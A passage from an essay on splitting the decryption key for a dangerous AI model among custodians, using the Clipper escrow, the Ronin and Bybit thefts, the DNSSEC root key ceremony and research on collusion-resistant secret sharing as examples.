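At least one officer from each agent had to be in the room, and if one stepped out, everybody left and the officers double-locked the door. When the batch was finished, they ran a program that erased the key data from memory and disk. They then locked the hard disks in a safe that neither agent could open alone, which suggests that the designers did not want to rely only on the program.

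The workstation wrote four copies of each component to floppy disks, which were kept in more than one place so that a fire at one site would not destroy every copy. The components were encrypted, so a thief needed one copy of each component plus the two numbers that unlocked them. The complete key also stayed in the chip. The telephone used it on every encrypted call, but the owner had no practical way to read it.

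After a wiretap, the officials had to erase the rebuilt key, and each escrow agent received a confirmation. If none arrived, the agents would alert the Department of Justice. Denning and Smid thought the audit records would expose anyone who kept a key too long. These checks would catch an official who forgot to erase the key, but not one who had already copied it. The designers made copying harder by never displaying a key on a screen.

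In written answers to a Senate subcommittee, NIST (1994) confirmed that nobody could put a new key into a chip whose old one had been released, so the owner's only remedy was new hardware. NIST objected to calling such a chip compromised, arguing that the officials could no longer decrypt once the wiretap ended, but that was true only if they had erased every copy of the key.

Joint key generation avoids this problem for the key but not for the model, which somebody had to train in readable form.

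### Several keys in one pair of hands

In March 2022, a thief took more than half a billion dollars from the "bridge" of Ronin, a network that the company Sky Mavis built for the online game Axie Infinity. The bridge held money that users had moved from the Ethereum blockchain. Nine computers called validators each had a key, and any withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. This was a multi-signature rule, in which each holder has a whole key instead of a share of one, but the threshold works the same way as in secret sharing.

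Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the attacker compromised one Sky Mavis employee and used that person's access to get into the company's systems and reach all four. Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game, ran another validator. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users, Axie DAO let the company sign various transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the attacker used it in March to get the fifth signature.

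Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the network's first public account, reports that five private keys were hacked. But it also says the attacker used the old permission to get Axie DAO's signature, which would not have required a copy of Axie DAO's key. Axie DAO may well have remained the only holder of its key, even though somebody else was able to use it.

The rules allowed any five validators to approve a withdrawal. Sky Mavis ran four, so it needed only one other validator, and the remaining five could approve a withdrawal without it. The forgotten permission let Sky Mavis, or anyone who broke into it, approve withdrawals alone.

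Ronin blamed the small number of validators and promised to add many more, with a long-term goal of over a hundred. Adding validators helps only if different people run them. Ronin also raised the threshold from five to eight, explaining that it had been five because some validators were lagging behind the network.

Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals. It noticed the theft after six days, when a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't because the money was gone. Someone who copies three shares and decrypts a copy of a model leaves every share and file in place, so that kind of theft may take longer to notice.

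The Clipper chip's two escrow agents were separate bodies with separate safes, but both belonged to the executive branch, under the President. The Department of Justice (1994) named them as NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce, and a division of the Treasury. Another key, common to all the chips, allowed officials to read a chip's serial number from an intercepted call. NIST told senators that the Department of Justice and the FBI each had half of this key, and the FBI is part of the Department of Justice. The Department of Justice also sponsored the system, the Attorney General set the rules for releasing keys, and the department's officials would check whether everyone had followed them.

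The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the usual escrow agent as an independent party with no interest in the transaction, legally bound by its rules and liable for its mistakes. In the Clipper scheme, by contrast, "third party" meant only someone who was not taking part in the telephone call. The people on the call also had little recourse against a careless agent. The Department of Justice's (1994) release procedures gave them no rights, and a breach of those procedures was not grounds for excluding lawfully acquired evidence.

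The division did protect callers from a dishonest clerk or a burglary at one site. A government attorney also had to confirm, for every request, that the wiretap was authorised. The agents had not yet released any operational keys when Denning and Smid wrote in 1994, so Clipper is evidence of a weak design and not of actual abuse. But dividing a key between two agents does not protect against somebody who can give orders to both.

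The administration seems to have taken this objection seriously. NIST reported in June 1994 that a working group was looking at escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments. A month later, Vice President Gore (1994) wrote to a member of Congress that any new system must allow private escrow agents, and that agents should be strictly liable for releasing keys without legal authority. NIST withdrew the Clipper standard as obsolete in 2015.

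To count the real holders, one can list everyone who can command, impersonate or log in as more than one custodian, then find the smallest number of these parties whose shares reach the threshold. If the university, the government institute and the auditor in the laboratory's scheme store their shares unencrypted with the same cloud provider, one of its administrators may be able to rebuild the key alone. The head of security, another of the five custodians, works for the laboratory, so the laboratory has a share even if it erased everything else. The list also goes out of date, as Sky Mavis learned from a permission that was still in place three months after it had stopped being needed.

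### Shares that somebody else controls

A custodian can have a share and pass every check on it, yet still not be free to use it. A *secure enclave*, an isolated part of a processor, makes this possible. An enclave can prove to outsiders what software it is running, and it is designed to stop the computer's owner from reading its contents.

*Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, calls a key *encumbered* when a mechanism such as an enclave enforces conditions on how its holder can use it. In their example, Alice creates her voting key inside an enclave whose software will sign a ballot only for Bob. She can then sell Mallory, who wants Bob to win, a reliable promise that if she votes, she will vote for Bob. Alice can still use the key for everything else, such as spending her own money.

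Cryptographers have long had *proofs of knowledge*, which let one person convince another that they know a secret number, usually without revealing it. Such a proof does not expose Alice's deal, because she and her enclave can together answer every question correctly even though nobody, including Alice, can use the key freely.

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, turned this idea into a working cryptocurrency wallet. Its software runs on a blockchain whose computers contain enclaves. The owner of an address can rent it to someone else, and the wallet can bar the owner from using the key until the rental ends. The rental leaves no direct trace on the blockchain, and the owner doesn't learn what the tenant does. A tenant can also put their own login key in a second enclave and sublet parts of their access, without the first wallet recording it.

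Both papers deal mainly with voting and cryptocurrency, but a share is a number like any other key, so the same method could apply to it. Suppose the dealer sends each share over a network, encrypted with the custodian's public key. A custodian who created the matching private key in an enclave could have the share delivered there and never see it. The enclave could confirm that the share is correct with Feldman's check. It could also withhold the share at a meeting unless a buyer approves its release. The custodian would still be on the list, but the buyer would control whether the share could be used.

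A buyer who only wants to read the secret doesn't need encumbrance, because a photograph of the share is enough. Encumbrance is worth paying for when the buyer wants to stop the custodian from using the share without permission. The custodian must never have seen the share, because otherwise the buyer can't tell whether a copy remains, which is the same problem custodians have with a dealer. Dealers who hand over shares on paper and in person therefore make this kind of sale difficult. An encumbered share is also easier to lose. Kelkar and colleagues point out that an enclave can go offline, so a briber who relies on one can be sure only that either the briber votes or nobody does.

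Their remedy is a proof of *complete knowledge*. It establishes that the person giving the proof could have read the whole secret while doing so, and could therefore use it for any purpose. They offer two ways to do this:

- The prover puts the secret into an enclave program that hands it back on request, and the enclave certifies that it is running this program. Kelkar and colleagues assume that nobody can practically run one enclave inside another. The enclave must also be sound, because an attacker who breaks it can forge the certificate. Researchers have found serious flaws in Intel's SGX, a widely available enclave, though Intel later patched them.

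- The prover solves a puzzle against the clock with a chip built for mining cryptocurrency. These chips accept only unencrypted input, so a prover who listens in on the connection will very probably learn the secret. The argument depends on the time limit being too tight for other hardware that could keep the input hidden.

Either way, Alice could recover her key without Mallory finding out, so Mallory has nothing reliable to buy. The method works with a broad class of ordinary proofs of knowledge. A custodian could probably give such a proof about a share by using the values that a dealer publishes for Feldman's check. The custodians would need to repeat the proof after every refresh.

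A proof of complete knowledge does not show that the prover is the only person who knows the secret. A custodian could give a valid proof and then email the share to a buyer. In Eyal's terms, the proof rules out a stolen share, but the share could still be either safe or leaked.

Kelkar and colleagues also use these proofs to show that one person knows two keys. An ordinary proof can't show this, because two people could produce it together without revealing their keys to each other. Custody would need a proof of the opposite, that different people hold the two shares. Two separate proofs wouldn't show that, because someone who secretly controls both shares could produce both proofs.

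### What the law treats as possession

Under section 734.18 of the US Export Administration Regulations, sending or storing controlled technology or software abroad is not an export if the material is unclassified and the sender has secured it with end-to-end encryption of a sufficient standard. The sender must also not intentionally store it in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo. End-to-end means that the material stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and that no third party receives the means of decrypting it. If a model's weights are subject to these controls at all, storing only the encrypted file in a foreign archive could fall within the exception.

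Shares are harder to classify, because the regulation does not mention them. A neighbouring provision, section 734.19, covers decryption keys and passwords. Anyone who sends one abroad, knowing that this will lead to an unauthorised release of the technology, needs the same permission as for sending the technology itself. One share of a 3-of-5 scheme cannot decrypt anything on its own, but sending a third share to people who already have two looks very much like sending the key. In cases between these, a regulator might ask whether the custodians as a group are a third party with the means of decryption, and a careful laboratory would get an answer before sending any shares.

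The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar view about personal data in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the list that linked the codes to people. The Court held that such data can be personal data for one party and not for another, depending on whether each has reasonable means of identifying the people. The data remained personal for the Board because it had the list, and the Board had to judge its duty to inform people from its own position at the time it collected the comments.

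The case concerned codes, not encryption, and most dangerous models and findings are not personal data. But where a finding includes patients' records, the same reasoning suggests that the laboratory with the key has personal data, while an archive with only the encrypted file may not. Whether a custodian with one share has personal data would presumably depend on how easily they could get two more.

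Courts can also order custodians to hand over what they have. In the United Kingdom, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets authorities who have lawfully obtained encrypted data require a person to disclose a key they hold. The Act's definition of a key includes data that give access only in combination with other keys, which seems to cover a share. A person who refuses can be imprisoned for up to two years, or up to five in cases involving national security or child indecency.

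In the United States, a person can sometimes resist such an order under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. Organisations have no such protection. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that someone who keeps an organisation's records can't refuse to produce them on the grounds of self-incrimination. A university with a share could still argue that an order is too broad or that the court lacks authority over it.

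A court that obtains two shares in this way still can't read the key. If the other three custodians are abroad, the court needs help from foreign authorities, which may take years or never come. But if the laboratory kept a copy, the court can order it to produce that copy without involving the custodians.

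## Agreement: what a reconstruction proves

Suppose the laboratory's dangerous model turns up decrypted on a university computer, and somebody asks who allowed this. The obvious answer is that three of the five custodians agreed to it, because the key needs three shares. That answer rests on five premises:

1. Somebody combined three valid shares.
2. Each share came from the custodian who had received it.
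3. Each of those custodians acted freely.
4. Each of them knew what they were opening, and why.
5. The use that followed was the one they had approved.

The mathematics guarantees only that nobody can work out the key from fewer than three shares, though Feldman's check can also show that the shares were genuine. Even this protection assumes that the dealer kept no copy of the key.

A share is a number that contains no record of when, why or how its holder gave it up. A share that a custodian supplies in January for a safety test works equally well in June for something else. Three custodians will also reconstruct the same key whether they agreed to do so after a month of debate or were forced at gunpoint.

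### Whether the right people took part

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates internet names into the numbers that computers use to find one another. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let a computer check that nobody has altered the answer. Each key is used to certify the keys below it, and a single root key is at the top. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the nonprofit ICANN, keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules, and publishes its rules under the older name IANA. A module will use the root key only after somebody inserts three of seven smartcards. Each card belongs to a different outside custodian, called a Crypto Officer.

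IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), which is published online, gives every card the same PIN, 11223344, so a module can't distinguish a Crypto Officer from someone who has stolen the officer's card. The protection comes from physical security at the facility. Each card stays there in a sealed bag inside a safe deposit box, and the officer takes home only a metal key to the box. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires anyone who wants a trusted role to first appear in person with a passport or similar document. Staff escort the officers whenever they are in the facility.

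IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) allows staff to force a box open in front of a witness if the officer's key is unavailable. Three cards in the module therefore show only that somebody opened three boxes. Showing that three officers opened them also requires evidence from the cameras, the logs and the other people in the room.

Custodians of a dangerous model need a similar check. If a share arrives by email, the recipient knows only that the sender had it. The custodian gives better evidence of agreement by handing the share over in person or sending it with a message signed by a separate key. The attackers at Ronin produced five valid signatures even though nobody responsible for a validator had decided to sign.

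### Whether they were free to refuse

Identity checks would not have prevented the Northern Bank robbery, because the two men who emptied the vault were authorized to open it. Such checks also do not reveal an encumbered share, whose real owner may be an absent buyer.

The usual remedy for coercion is to spread the custodians across several countries, which hinders both courts and robbers. The root key's backup works roughly this way. Seven more custodians, called Recovery Key Share Holders, each keep a share in a nearby bank or similar store, and any five shares can rebuild the key that protects the backups. Unlike the smartcards, this is true threshold secret sharing. Distance is less useful against pressure that can be applied from anywhere, such as a threat to a custodian's career.

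Kelkar and colleagues describe two further defences from electronic voting. A coerced voter can give the coercer a fake key, or vote again later to cancel the first vote. Neither transfers well to custody. A threatened custodian could hand over a false share, but if the dealer published the values for Feldman's check, the robber can use them to detect it. And custodians cannot cancel a reconstruction the way a voter can cancel a vote.

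Delay is more promising. If a separate archive stores the encrypted model and waits two weeks before releasing it, a custodian who gave up a share under threat has time to warn the others. The robber then has to control the custodian for two weeks instead of one night. This works only if the robber doesn't already have a copy of the encrypted model.

### What the signers at Bybit saw

On 21 February 2025, thieves emptied a wallet belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI put the loss at about $1.5 billion in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Like Ronin, Bybit used a multi-signature system. A transfer needed at least three signatures, and the thieves got them from Bybit's authorised signers.

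The signers proposed and approved transfers through a website run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. According to Safe's account, quoted in *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (The Hacker News, 2025), the attackers compromised a developer's laptop and hijacked login tokens for Safe's cloud account, which got them past the extra login checks. They could then alter the code that Safe's website sent to its customers' browsers.

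Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what the altered code did:

1. It checked whether the user was one of Bybit's signers. For anyone else, the site worked normally.
2. It saved a copy of the transfer that the signer meant to approve.
3. It replaced the transfer with a different instruction and sent that to the signer's wallet for signature.
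4. It put the original transfer back beside the new signature and passed both on to the other signers.

Rivas and colleagues infer that the website showed every signer the routine transfer they expected. The instruction they signed made Bybit's wallet run a short program written by the attackers, which replaced the address of the wallet's code with the address of their own. This moved no money, but it let the attackers take everything without another signature. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports, citing an investigation by the security firm Sygnia, that the altered code was gone from Safe's site two minutes after the theft.

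On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits (2025) wrote in *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* that the attackers had probably compromised several signers' devices. Later investigations pointed to Safe instead. According to Bybit, two outside firms found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. The signatures were valid and came from the right people, and none of these accounts mentions coercion, but the signers did not know what they were signing.

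The signers had a chance to notice the altered instruction, because a signer's wallet displays its own request, separately from the website. But some hardware wallets show no readable details, and others show a list of fields containing long strings of characters. The clearest sign was the field for the type of operation, which read 1 where Bybit's ordinary transfers had 0. Even this was not conclusive, because Bybit had sent a legitimate instruction of the same type on 14 January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the website and did not check carefully, but say that designers should expect this.

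More signers would probably not have helped. The threshold was three people, but all three relied on the same website for their information, and a fourth or fifth signer using it would have seen the same thing.

Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that could make only the few kinds of transfer Bybit needed, so that the signers' devices could describe each one in plain terms. They also suggest a separate service that checks transactions against preset rules. The attackers submitted the signed instruction themselves, so such a service could block a theft only if the wallet rejected any transaction the service had not approved.

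Custodians of a divided key are more exposed than Bybit's signers, because investigators could later read the instruction that Bybit's signers had signed. If three custodians read on a laboratory's website that they are opening one file for a government test, their shares will not show later that someone opened it for a customer instead.

A written request can fill this gap. It should identify the encrypted file by its hash and state who will use the file, for what purpose, on which machine, and by what date they will erase the readable copy. Custodians should receive the request by a route that the laboratory doesn't control and use their own equipment to check the hash against the one they recorded when they received their shares. They can then telephone one another and read the request aloud. These steps are inexpensive and would force an attacker to get past several separate systems.

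### Whether the use stayed within the approval

Bybit's signers each approved one instruction, which gave the attackers lasting control of the wallet. Reconstruction also gives lasting control, even when nobody is lying. Custodians may approve a week of testing, but whoever has the decrypted model can keep using it without any more shares.

IANA limits the use of the root key much more tightly. Staff may use it only to sign the set of keys for the root zone, or to prove that they have it. No signature may be valid for more than 21 days or expire more than 180 days ahead. The key leaves the module only in encrypted form, for backup or transport between sites, and enough Crypto Officers must stay in the room while the module is active. After they leave, the signatures they made remain outside the module but soon expire.

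Even here, the officers do not settle everything. The files from IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), held on 12 August, include logs for four alternative sets of signatures. ICANN had planned a change of root key for October. One set continues the change, another extends the current phase, and the other two back out of the change. Preparing all four is sensible because the operators can retreat from a failing change without calling everyone back to California. But it means the officers approved a range of uses, presumably leaving the operators to choose among them later, and an officer who objected to one of the four would have had to say so that afternoon.

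A secure enclave might impose comparable limits on a model by running only the approved test, but the custodians of a written finding have to rely on the reader's promise.

### The root key ceremony, step by step

PTI calls the meeting at which it uses the root key a ceremony, and normally holds one every quarter. Each ceremony prepares the signatures for the following quarter. The 2022 procedure requires these people for an ordinary signing:

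| Role | Number needed | Part in the ceremony |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | 1 | Runs the ceremony and holds a guard key that every deposit box also needs |
| Internal Witness | 2 | Watch and attest that everyone followed the procedure |
| Safe Security Controller 1 | 1 of 2 | Knows the combination of the safe with the modules |
| Safe Security Controller 2 | 1 of 2 | Knows the combination of the safe with the deposit boxes |
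| Crypto Officer | 3 of 7 | Bring the keys to their own deposit boxes |
| System Administrator | 1 | Deals with equipment failures |

Nobody may be both kinds of safe controller, and each Crypto Officer serves only one of the two facilities. The steps are as follows:

1. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, sends a file containing the keys that it wants signed. Staff compute the file's hash and confirm it with Verisign by another route, such as a telephone call.
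2. The administrator and a witness take the safe controllers into the safe room, where the controllers open the two safes. Each Crypto Officer opens a deposit box together with the administrator and takes out a smartcard.
3. Three officers' cards go into the module one at a time and activate it.
4. The administrator loads Verisign's file. Either a Verisign representative whom the participants know reads out the hash, in person or over a loudspeaker phone, or the software traces the file to Verisign's previous request.
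5. The module signs the keys. Staff export the signatures and deactivate it.
6. Before anyone leaves, the participants seal the equipment and cards in tamper-evident bags and return them to the safes.

Staff write a detailed script beforehand. If something unexpected happens, staff handle it as an incident, and the administrator consults a witness before deciding what to do. Outside witnesses, including auditors, can attend under escort. IANA broadcast the August 2026 ceremony live and published the proposed script, an annotated copy, footage from three cameras and the computer logs. It also published the signing computer's operating system with its hash, so outsiders can examine it.

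The Crypto Officers attend partly to observe the ceremony and partly so that others can see them there. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* lists giving feedback during the ceremony and reporting back to the wider community among their duties. This role may matter more than the smartcards, which are kept in PTI's own building and have a PIN that anybody can look up.

PTI designed these combinations of people so that, if 5% of them are dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to misuse the key is less than one in a million. An ordinary signing meets that target. Suppose two people hold each of four roles: administrator, witness and the two kinds of safe controller. The chance that at least one is dishonest is 9.75% for each role, and the chance of at least three dishonest Crypto Officers among seven is about 0.38%. Multiplying the five probabilities gives roughly one in three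 million. But the calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's, and it leaves out deception, which did not require a dishonest signer at Bybit.

The ceremony is a good guide to checking identity, using witnesses and keeping records. It is less helpful on judgement, because the officers approve almost the same operation every quarter and can compare it with the last one. Custodians of a dangerous model might meet once in five years to consider a request nobody has made before.

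### Refusing, being absent and changing one's mind

An unopened secret doesn't prove that the custodians refused to open it, because they may all have agreed and still been unable to. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research couldn't read the votes in its election because a key had been lost. PTI plans for smaller failures of this kind. It keeps the following day free in case a ceremony can't go ahead, and it has procedures for forcing open a safe whose combination nobody can supply.

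A person who accepts a share agrees to store it safely and to consider requests, but does not agree in advance to open the secret. If custodians had to supply their shares whenever somebody filled in the right form, they would do little more than store them. No contract binds the root key's outside custodians to carry out their duties, which leaves them free to refuse requests but also means they may not turn up.

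Refusals and absences have the same effect in a threshold scheme. If only two custodians in a 3-of-5 scheme offer their shares, the file stays closed whether the other three object or are on holiday. The laboratory should look for an absent custodian and eventually replace them, but it should accept a refusal. A laboratory that can replace anyone it calls unavailable can remove custodians who refuse. IANA's procedure requires staff to try every known means of reaching a missing share holder, and suggests that each holder name an emergency contact. Custodians could also give a signed yes or no to every request, so that nobody has to interpret silence.

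Signed answers would also record dissent. If three custodians agree and two object, the key opens the file just as it would after a unanimous vote, and the objections are lost unless somebody wrote them down.

Custodians can change their minds only while they still control their shares. If the laboratory collects shares one at a time over a week, the first custodian to send one cannot withdraw it, even if the second raises an objection that the first finds convincing. A fairer procedure is to collect all the answers first, allow a few days for second thoughts, and bring the shares together at a single meeting. The root key ceremony goes further, because the rules require enough officers to remain while the module is active. If only three had come, an officer who became suspicious halfway through could stop the ceremony by leaving. Custodians who have already reconstructed a key on somebody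 else's computer cannot prevent its use by leaving.

### What a custody charter must settle

Custodians need to agree most of this before anybody asks them to open the secret. The root key's rules cover the main points, though they answer some of them more easily than a charter for a dangerous result could:

| Subject | Rule for the root key | Question for custodians of a dangerous result |
|---|---|---|
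| Permitted purposes | Signing the root zone's keys, or proving possession of the root key | Which tests may take place, who may run them, and could publication ever be a purpose? |
| Information | A script for the ceremony and a hash of the request | Who assesses the risk, and can custodians ask for a second opinion? |
| Time to deliberate | PTI must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice | How long do custodians have, and who can shorten it? |
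| Record | Video, logs and an annotated script | Who writes down the reasons, and who may read them? |
| Emergencies | PTI may prepare extra signatures in advance, with executive approval | Who can declare an emergency, and what can they do in it? |
| Removal | A departing officer hands over, and staff change the lock | What are the grounds, and can removal happen during a request? |
| Appointment | ICANN chooses volunteers from outside ICANN, PTI and Verisign | Can the laboratory choose enough custodians to reach the threshold? |

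A permitted purpose should be narrow enough that a violation is possible to identify. "Safety research" would cover almost anything a laboratory does, but custodians can tell whether a named team ran a named test and finished by the agreed date. The charter should also say what happens if the team didn't, because by then the custodians can no longer withhold their shares as a sanction.

Information is the hardest item to satisfy for findings. A custodian who must judge whether to release a method for making a pathogen spread more easily may want to read it, but every custodian who reads it can then leak it. One compromise is to let an adviser who holds no share read the finding and report on the risks without giving the details. The custodians then depend heavily on that adviser, much as Bybit's signers depended on a single website. Two advisers who do not consult each other would be better,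 but one more person could then leak the finding.

The reasons for a decision matter because custody can outlast the original holders. Someone who takes over a share in ten years will want to know why the group refused a similar request and whether the objection still holds. The group might need to restrict access to the record of its reasons if that record reveals what is dangerous about the result.

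In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, IANA changed its rules for cases when future ceremonies might be impossible. PTI may now prepare signatures further ahead than usual, store them securely and release them when they are due. PTI, Verisign and the executives of both must consent. The officers in effect approve several quarters of signatures at once, and PTI then controls them. A theft would do limited damage because each signature covers particular keys for a fixed period. Theft of a decrypted model kept ready for emergencies would have no such limit. It therefore seems safer for an emergency rule to shorten the notice period and name substitute custodians than to lower the threshold or prepare a decrypted copy.

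The removal of custodians has hardly been tested in the root key system. When ICANN reviewed the system in *Root KSK TCR Review* (2014), one of the first 21 custodians had resigned and ICANN had removed none. Custody of a dangerous model could cause more disputes. The charter should at least bar a party from removing custodians while its own request is pending. It should also require a share refresh after each departure.

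### Whom the custodians can speak for

ICANN calls the root key's outside custodians Trusted Community Representatives. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* explains that their participation is meant to improve confidence in DNSSEC among the wider internet community. They are representatives in a loose sense, because internet users did not elect them and can't vote them out. ICANN, which they help to watch, selects them from people who submit statements of interest.

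For the root key this is probably good enough. Nearly everybody who depends on the key wants PTI to sign the correct keys and nothing else, so the officers don't have to decide whose interests should come first. Outsiders can also watch the ceremony and check much of the result.

A dangerous model is different because the people affected may disagree. Some would benefit from a defence that researchers can develop only by opening the model, and others would suffer if it leaked. Most would not know that it exists. Five custodians can carefully judge the request to open it, but their agreement does not mean that the people affected have accepted the risk.

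Defenders of custody can rightly reply that this standard is impossible to meet, since nobody can ask everyone who might suffer from a leak, and that people routinely make decisions for others. But those who do so usually have some authority from outside the group. For example, legislators face elections, and courts can overrule a trustee. An ethics committee can approve a medical trial, but each patient still has to agree to take part. Custodians are most like the committee, except that the people a leak might harm are not asked to agree.

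Custodians need less authority to refuse a request than to grant it, because a refused laboratory can come back next year with better evidence, whereas a mistaken approval may be impossible to reverse. They still need some authority to refuse, because refusal can also do harm. If the finding would help doctors during an epidemic, for instance, the people who go without treatment did not choose the custodians either.

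Custodians would have a stronger claim to act for the public if a legislature or an international body appointed some of them, and if at least one came from a place that would bear the risk without sharing in the laboratory's profits. They could also publish their rules and the number of requests they had approved and refused, even where the details had to stay secret. Publishing their names is harder to recommend, because it would help thieves target them.

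## Collusion among custodians

A charter can't stop custodians who choose to ignore it. Three of the five could skip the meeting, read their shares to one another over the telephone, and use a computer to work out the key in a fraction of a second. Every share would still be in place, so the laboratory would have no reason to suspect anything. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* that the dealer can't tell that this has happened without listening in on the custodians, let alone prove it to anyone.

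If a separate archive has the only copy of the encrypted model, colluding custodians have to request it, and the archive will at least notice. Custodians who have their own copies can decrypt the model without asking anyone. In *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow*, Mangipudi, Lu and colleagues (2021) name "premature and undetectable unlocking" as a weakness of threshold systems meant to open a message only when some condition is met.

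### Colluding without showing a share

Custodians who distrust one another can still collude. *Secure multi-party computation* is a family of methods by which several people compute a result from private numbers without revealing those numbers. In the earlier example, custodians 1, 2 and 3 have shares of 64, 3 and 53, and the secret is 3·64 − 3·3 + 53 modulo 97. Each custodian first works out their own term, which gives 95, 88 and 53. They then break that term into three random pieces, keep one and send one to each of the others:

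| | Piece for custodian 1 | Piece for custodian 2 | Piece for custodian 3 | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From custodian 1 | 20 | 50 | 25 | 95 |
| From custodian 2 | 11 | 70 | 7 | 88 |
| From custodian 3 | 40 | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Total (modulo 97) | 71 | 28 | 40 | 42 |

Each custodian announces only the total of the pieces they received, and the three totals add up to the secret. Custodian 1 can work out that the other two terms add up to 44, but not what either of them is.

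More elaborate protocols can hide the secret too, revealing to the colluders only the one fact about it that they want. This makes evidence of collusion hard to get. Dziembowski and colleagues give three reasons why the dealer could not solve this by signing every share. A signed share found with a colleague is meant to prove that its holder passed it on, but the holder can remove the signature and send the bare number. In a joint computation, no share is passed on at all. And the dealer knows every share and signature, so a dishonest dealer with one cooperating custodian could frame any of the others.

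### Tracing a share that somebody sold

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical buyer, Trudy, who advertises online for shares of Alice's secret. She pays $100 to each server that runs its share through a function she supplies and sends her only the output. The function may strip out identifying marks or encrypt the result. A program called a reconstruction box recovers the secret from enough of these outputs.

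Bob runs one of the servers. If he is the only seller, Trudy learns nothing, so he has done no harm. If many others are selling, he would rather not miss out on $100. With an ordinary scheme such as Shamir's, he also runs no legal risk, because Alice made his share and could have computed anything he sold. In *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem describe the same problem for a group that sells a working decryption key with no trace of the sellers in it, and they call this a "risk-free profit".

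In Goyal and colleagues' remedy, Alice and each server create the share together, so Alice never sees it. If she later gets hold of Trudy's functions, the box and the outputs the servers sent in, a tracing procedure can identify a seller and produce evidence for a court. A dishonest Alice can't produce such evidence against an honest server, even if all the other servers help her. The construction needs a threshold of at least four, so the laboratory would have to give up its 3-of-5 scheme to use it.

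Tracing depends on capturing what the sellers sent. Goyal and colleagues suggest that Trudy, the buyer, might be working for Alice, might sell the material on to her, or might be arrested. A foreign intelligence service that wanted a dangerous model would be less likely to give the material up. Their model also excludes joint computation, and they describe tracing as a deterrent rather than a complete defence.

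In the later model of *Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024), as Farràs and Guiot (2025) explain it, corrupt custodians build a box that reconstructs the secret when given enough valid shares. To trace at least one of them, the investigator needs only to try inputs and observe the outputs. Farràs and Guiot extended the method beyond thresholds to general access structures, which would include the rule for the two governments. But in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (2026), they also proved an impossibility result for boxes that retain earlier inputs, which can presumably detect testing.

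### Letting one colluder prove it

The scheme by Dziembowski and colleagues relies on one of the colluders to betray the rest, so it doesn't need to capture anything. The judge in their scheme can be a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Each custodian puts a deposit into the contract before the dealer divides the secret. If somebody proves before the agreed opening date that a custodian took part in an illegal reconstruction, the contract confiscates that custodian's deposit. A public noticeboard would work instead of a contract if the custodians have reputations to lose.

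The scheme offers two guarantees. *Punishability* means that if enough custodians illegally reconstruct the secret, or learn anything about it, at least one of them can produce a proof that convinces the judge. *Unframability* means that nobody can produce such a proof against an honest custodian, even if the dealer and all the other custodians work together.

To achieve punishability, Dziembowski and colleagues had to deal with joint computation, so their scheme makes anyone who wants the secret compute a great many hashes. One machine can do this quickly. Several people computing a hash jointly, without showing one another the input, are slower by orders of magnitude, because common hash functions lack the algebraic structure that joint computation exploits. Colluders who want to finish in time therefore have to let somebody do the hashing on their own machine, and that person's record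 of what the machine hashed becomes the evidence against another colluder.

Only one colluder may end up with evidence, though. The colluders could pick a leader at random and send the leader all their data, so an informer whom the dealer had planted among the custodians might be unable to prove anything.

The scheme also gives no protection when one party controls enough shares to reach the threshold, as Sky Mavis in effect did at Ronin, because that party needs no accomplice and so has none to fear. It suits secrets that will become public anyway, such as sealed bids, votes or a document under embargo, because the proofs mean nothing once a legal opening has taken place. Custodians of a dangerous model might never reach an opening date, so their deposits would stay locked up for decades. They would also have decades to compute hashes jointly, however slowly, whereas bidders in an auction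 might have an hour. The dealer would have to demand far more hashing or periodically divide a new key.

Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) strengthened the scheme against colluders who use a trusted third party, such as their own smart contract. In their version, honest custodians no longer have to compute hashes jointly when a dealer divides a secret.

### A race to report

Colluders might also rent a cloud computer that works on encrypted shares, or use a method nobody has thought of yet. In *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Gong, Kate and colleagues therefore make no assumption about how custodians collude. Their simplest rule rewards the first custodian who proves they know something about the secret, and penalises everyone else.

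In a 3-of-5 scheme, suppose two of three possible colluders care about money. Only one of them can report first, so the slower one expects to lose a deposit and stays out, leaving the third colluder one share short. Gong and colleagues call a custodian *malicious* if they may do anything, including harm themselves. The rule works with one malicious custodian in this scheme but fails with two, because the remaining colluder can join them, report first and collect the reward. The two uninvolved custodians then lose their deposits.

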